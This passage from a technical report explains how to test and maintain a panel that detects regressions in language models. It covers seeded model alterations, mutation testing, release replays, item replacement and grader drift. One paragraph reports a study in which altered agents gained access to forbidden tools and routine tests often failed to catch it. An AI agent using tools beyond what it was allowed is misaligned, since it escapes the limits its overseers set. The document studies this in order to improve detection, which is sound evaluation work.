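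Simulation can also show that a rule is too cautious. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) tested a rule based on the range of repeated scores and found a false-alarm rate of 1.2% with three repeats and below 0.01% with five or more. Such a strict rule will miss many changes that a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would catch.

### Seeding known changes

To measure how well the panel detects change, the team runs it on deliberately altered versions of the model. The team could fine-tune the model on a small amount of data, quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits), or add an instruction to the system prompt. Customers who can't change a model's weights can still change the system prompt. The changes should range from subtle to severe, as in TinyChange, so that the team can see where detection begins to fail.

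For each change on its list, the team needs at least one altered version of the model in which the change is about the smallest worth catching. If the change is too strong, the team can dilute it by mixing answers from the altered and original versions. For example, if the altered version breaks the required format half the time and the original never does, taking 10% of the answers from the altered version simulates a 5% failure rate. Mixing answers this way also resembles a fault that affects only some servers.

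Past incidents make good test cases because nobody designed them to suit the panel. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff missed the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code during internal use partly because they were using different builds from the public. A team could restore each of its own past faults and check whether the current panel detects it, using the same build customers receive.

It helps if the person making new alterations has not seen the panel. Otherwise the same blind spot can affect both the panel's items and the alterations meant to test them.

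### What mutation testing adds

Software engineers use a similar method called mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and run their tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant by detecting its fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied this to ten systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. They made 1,084 mutants, for example by removing a handoff between two agents or allowing an agent to use a forbidden tool. They then ran three sets of tests, modeled on common practice, on these mutants. The best set, which imitated a developer's quick checks, detected 72% of the mutants that changed how the agents worked together.

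All three sets did worse on permissions. They caught only 40% to 56% of the mutants that could lead an agent to use a forbidden tool, because an agent that gains access to a tool often has no reason to use it during an ordinary task. A fourth set, which explicitly asked agents to use each forbidden tool, necessarily caught all of them, since the study counted only mutants that this set could detect. The other sets' low detection rates still show why a panel needs items that invite the forbidden behavior.

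A panel for language models needs two scores, the share of altered versions it misses and the share of unchanged versions it flags. A mutation score covers only the misses. That is enough for ordinary software, which usually gives the same result every time, so a different result means that the test has found the mutant. A language model's results vary from run to run, so a test can also flag an unchanged version. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a mutant as detected if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behavior. Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual steps in 20% of runs. This rule would flag it on about 10% of tests, and a set of 13 tests would have a 76% chance of flagging it at least once.

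A panel that catches 18 of 20 altered versions but flags 6 of 20 unchanged ones has a higher mutation score (the share of altered versions caught) than a panel that catches 15 and flags 1. A team that holds back a release after every alarm might still prefer the second panel because it raises fewer false alarms. The detection rates are also imprecise with only 20 altered versions. For the panel that catches 15, the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 91%.

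Evidence from software is mixed on whether tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found that real high-priority bugs were often linked to mutants that the existing tests had missed. But *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research in which mutation scores correlated only weakly with detection of real faults after accounting for the number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also found mostly weak correlations, although they were moderate to strong when it averaged the results for each model that had written tests. Seeded changes are therefore good for finding gaps in a panel, but the share of them that a panel catches is not a reliable estimate of how many real regressions it will catch.

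### Replaying past releases

Past releases provide real changes for testing the panel. The team chooses a panel using only results from before a certain date, then applies it to each later release in order and compares the panel's verdicts with the full bank's. She and Lin also split their data by date, and they suggest that future work count missed regressions, false alarms and disagreements with decisions based on the full benchmark.

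Suppose the full bank found a regression in 10 of 40 past updates, and the panel caught 7 of the 10 and raised an alarm on 2 of the other 30. The observed miss rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. Most teams have too few past regressions for a precise estimate, so they need seeded changes as well. A replay also can't include a regression that the full bank missed, unless the team adds it from incident records.

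### Replacing items

Items lose value as models improve. In *SPRING-5*, a newer model solved four groups of tasks without help, so differences between methods on those tasks were only noise. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which by 2023 could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT but remained in wide use after 2024. In a monitoring panel, an ability item that the model now always passes can become a ceiling item, and the team then needs a harder ability item to replace it.

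A model can also pass an item because the item leaked into its training data. A team can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and seeing whether the model does much better on the old ones. A leak is also a likely explanation if an item becomes easier for models from many developers while similar items do not. The same paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, which a team could use to look for this pattern.

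Makers of human tests track these problems continuously. In *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the system Duolingo uses for its English test. The methods they describe for tracking changes in difficulty include CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. Experts, not the software, decide which items to retire. They also calculate effective bank size, the number of items in the bank divided by the number used in each session, and recommend at least 20 for high-stakes tests. Drawing 200 items per release from a bank of 5,000 gives 25, while a fixed panel has an effective bank size of 1 because every release uses all of it.

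Faulty items can be hard to recognize. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four kinds: items with a wrong answer key, faulty grading, an ambiguous question, or a task that tests the wrong skill. Its method checks whether models that do well on one item also tend to do well on the others. For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in scores on one can be explained by a steadily rising function of scores on the other. It then averages these values for each item, and human reviewers check the items with the lowest averages first.

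*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for items on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, using 20 answers per item from each of six models. On GSM8K, the method flagged 3.8% of items with one family of models and 28.1% with a mixed group, so a flag alone isn't enough to conclude that an item is faulty. Deleting flagged items automatically would be especially risky for a monitoring panel, where an unusual item may be the only one that tests a certain refusal.

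### Changing graders and linking panels

A new version of a grading model can shift scores more than the update being tested does. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared language models as graders of student essays, and all five version changes altered how severely the model graded, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. The fixed, human-graded answers that Li used can reveal such a shift, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends checking for one before the new grader scores anything important. If the new grader can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones, the team should not use it. If it ranks answers differently, the team should have it regrade the old answers, which is possible only if the team saved the answers and not just the scores. A simple correction is enough only if the new grader raises or lowers all scores in the same way.

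When a team replaces part of a panel, it can use the shared items to put new scores on the old scale. Suppose 30 items appear in both panels, and their average difficulty is 0.2 on the old ability scale and −0.1 on the new one. Adding 0.3 to abilities on the new scale makes them comparable with the old ones. Before calculating this shift, the team should exclude any shared item whose difficulty has moved much more than the rest, since the item may have leaked or its grading may have changed. *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design*, by van der Linden, covers ways to build tests whose scores are comparable. A simpler safeguard is to run both complete panels once on the same version, so that any score difference beyond noise must come from the items.

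A full run of the bank every few releases shows whether the panel still works. She and Lin name major changes to the system and lasting shifts in the results on individual questions as reasons to recalibrate. A change of grader or a regression that the panel missed is another good reason. After recalibrating, the team has to repeat the tests on unchanged and altered versions, because the old miss and false-alarm rates apply only to the old panel.
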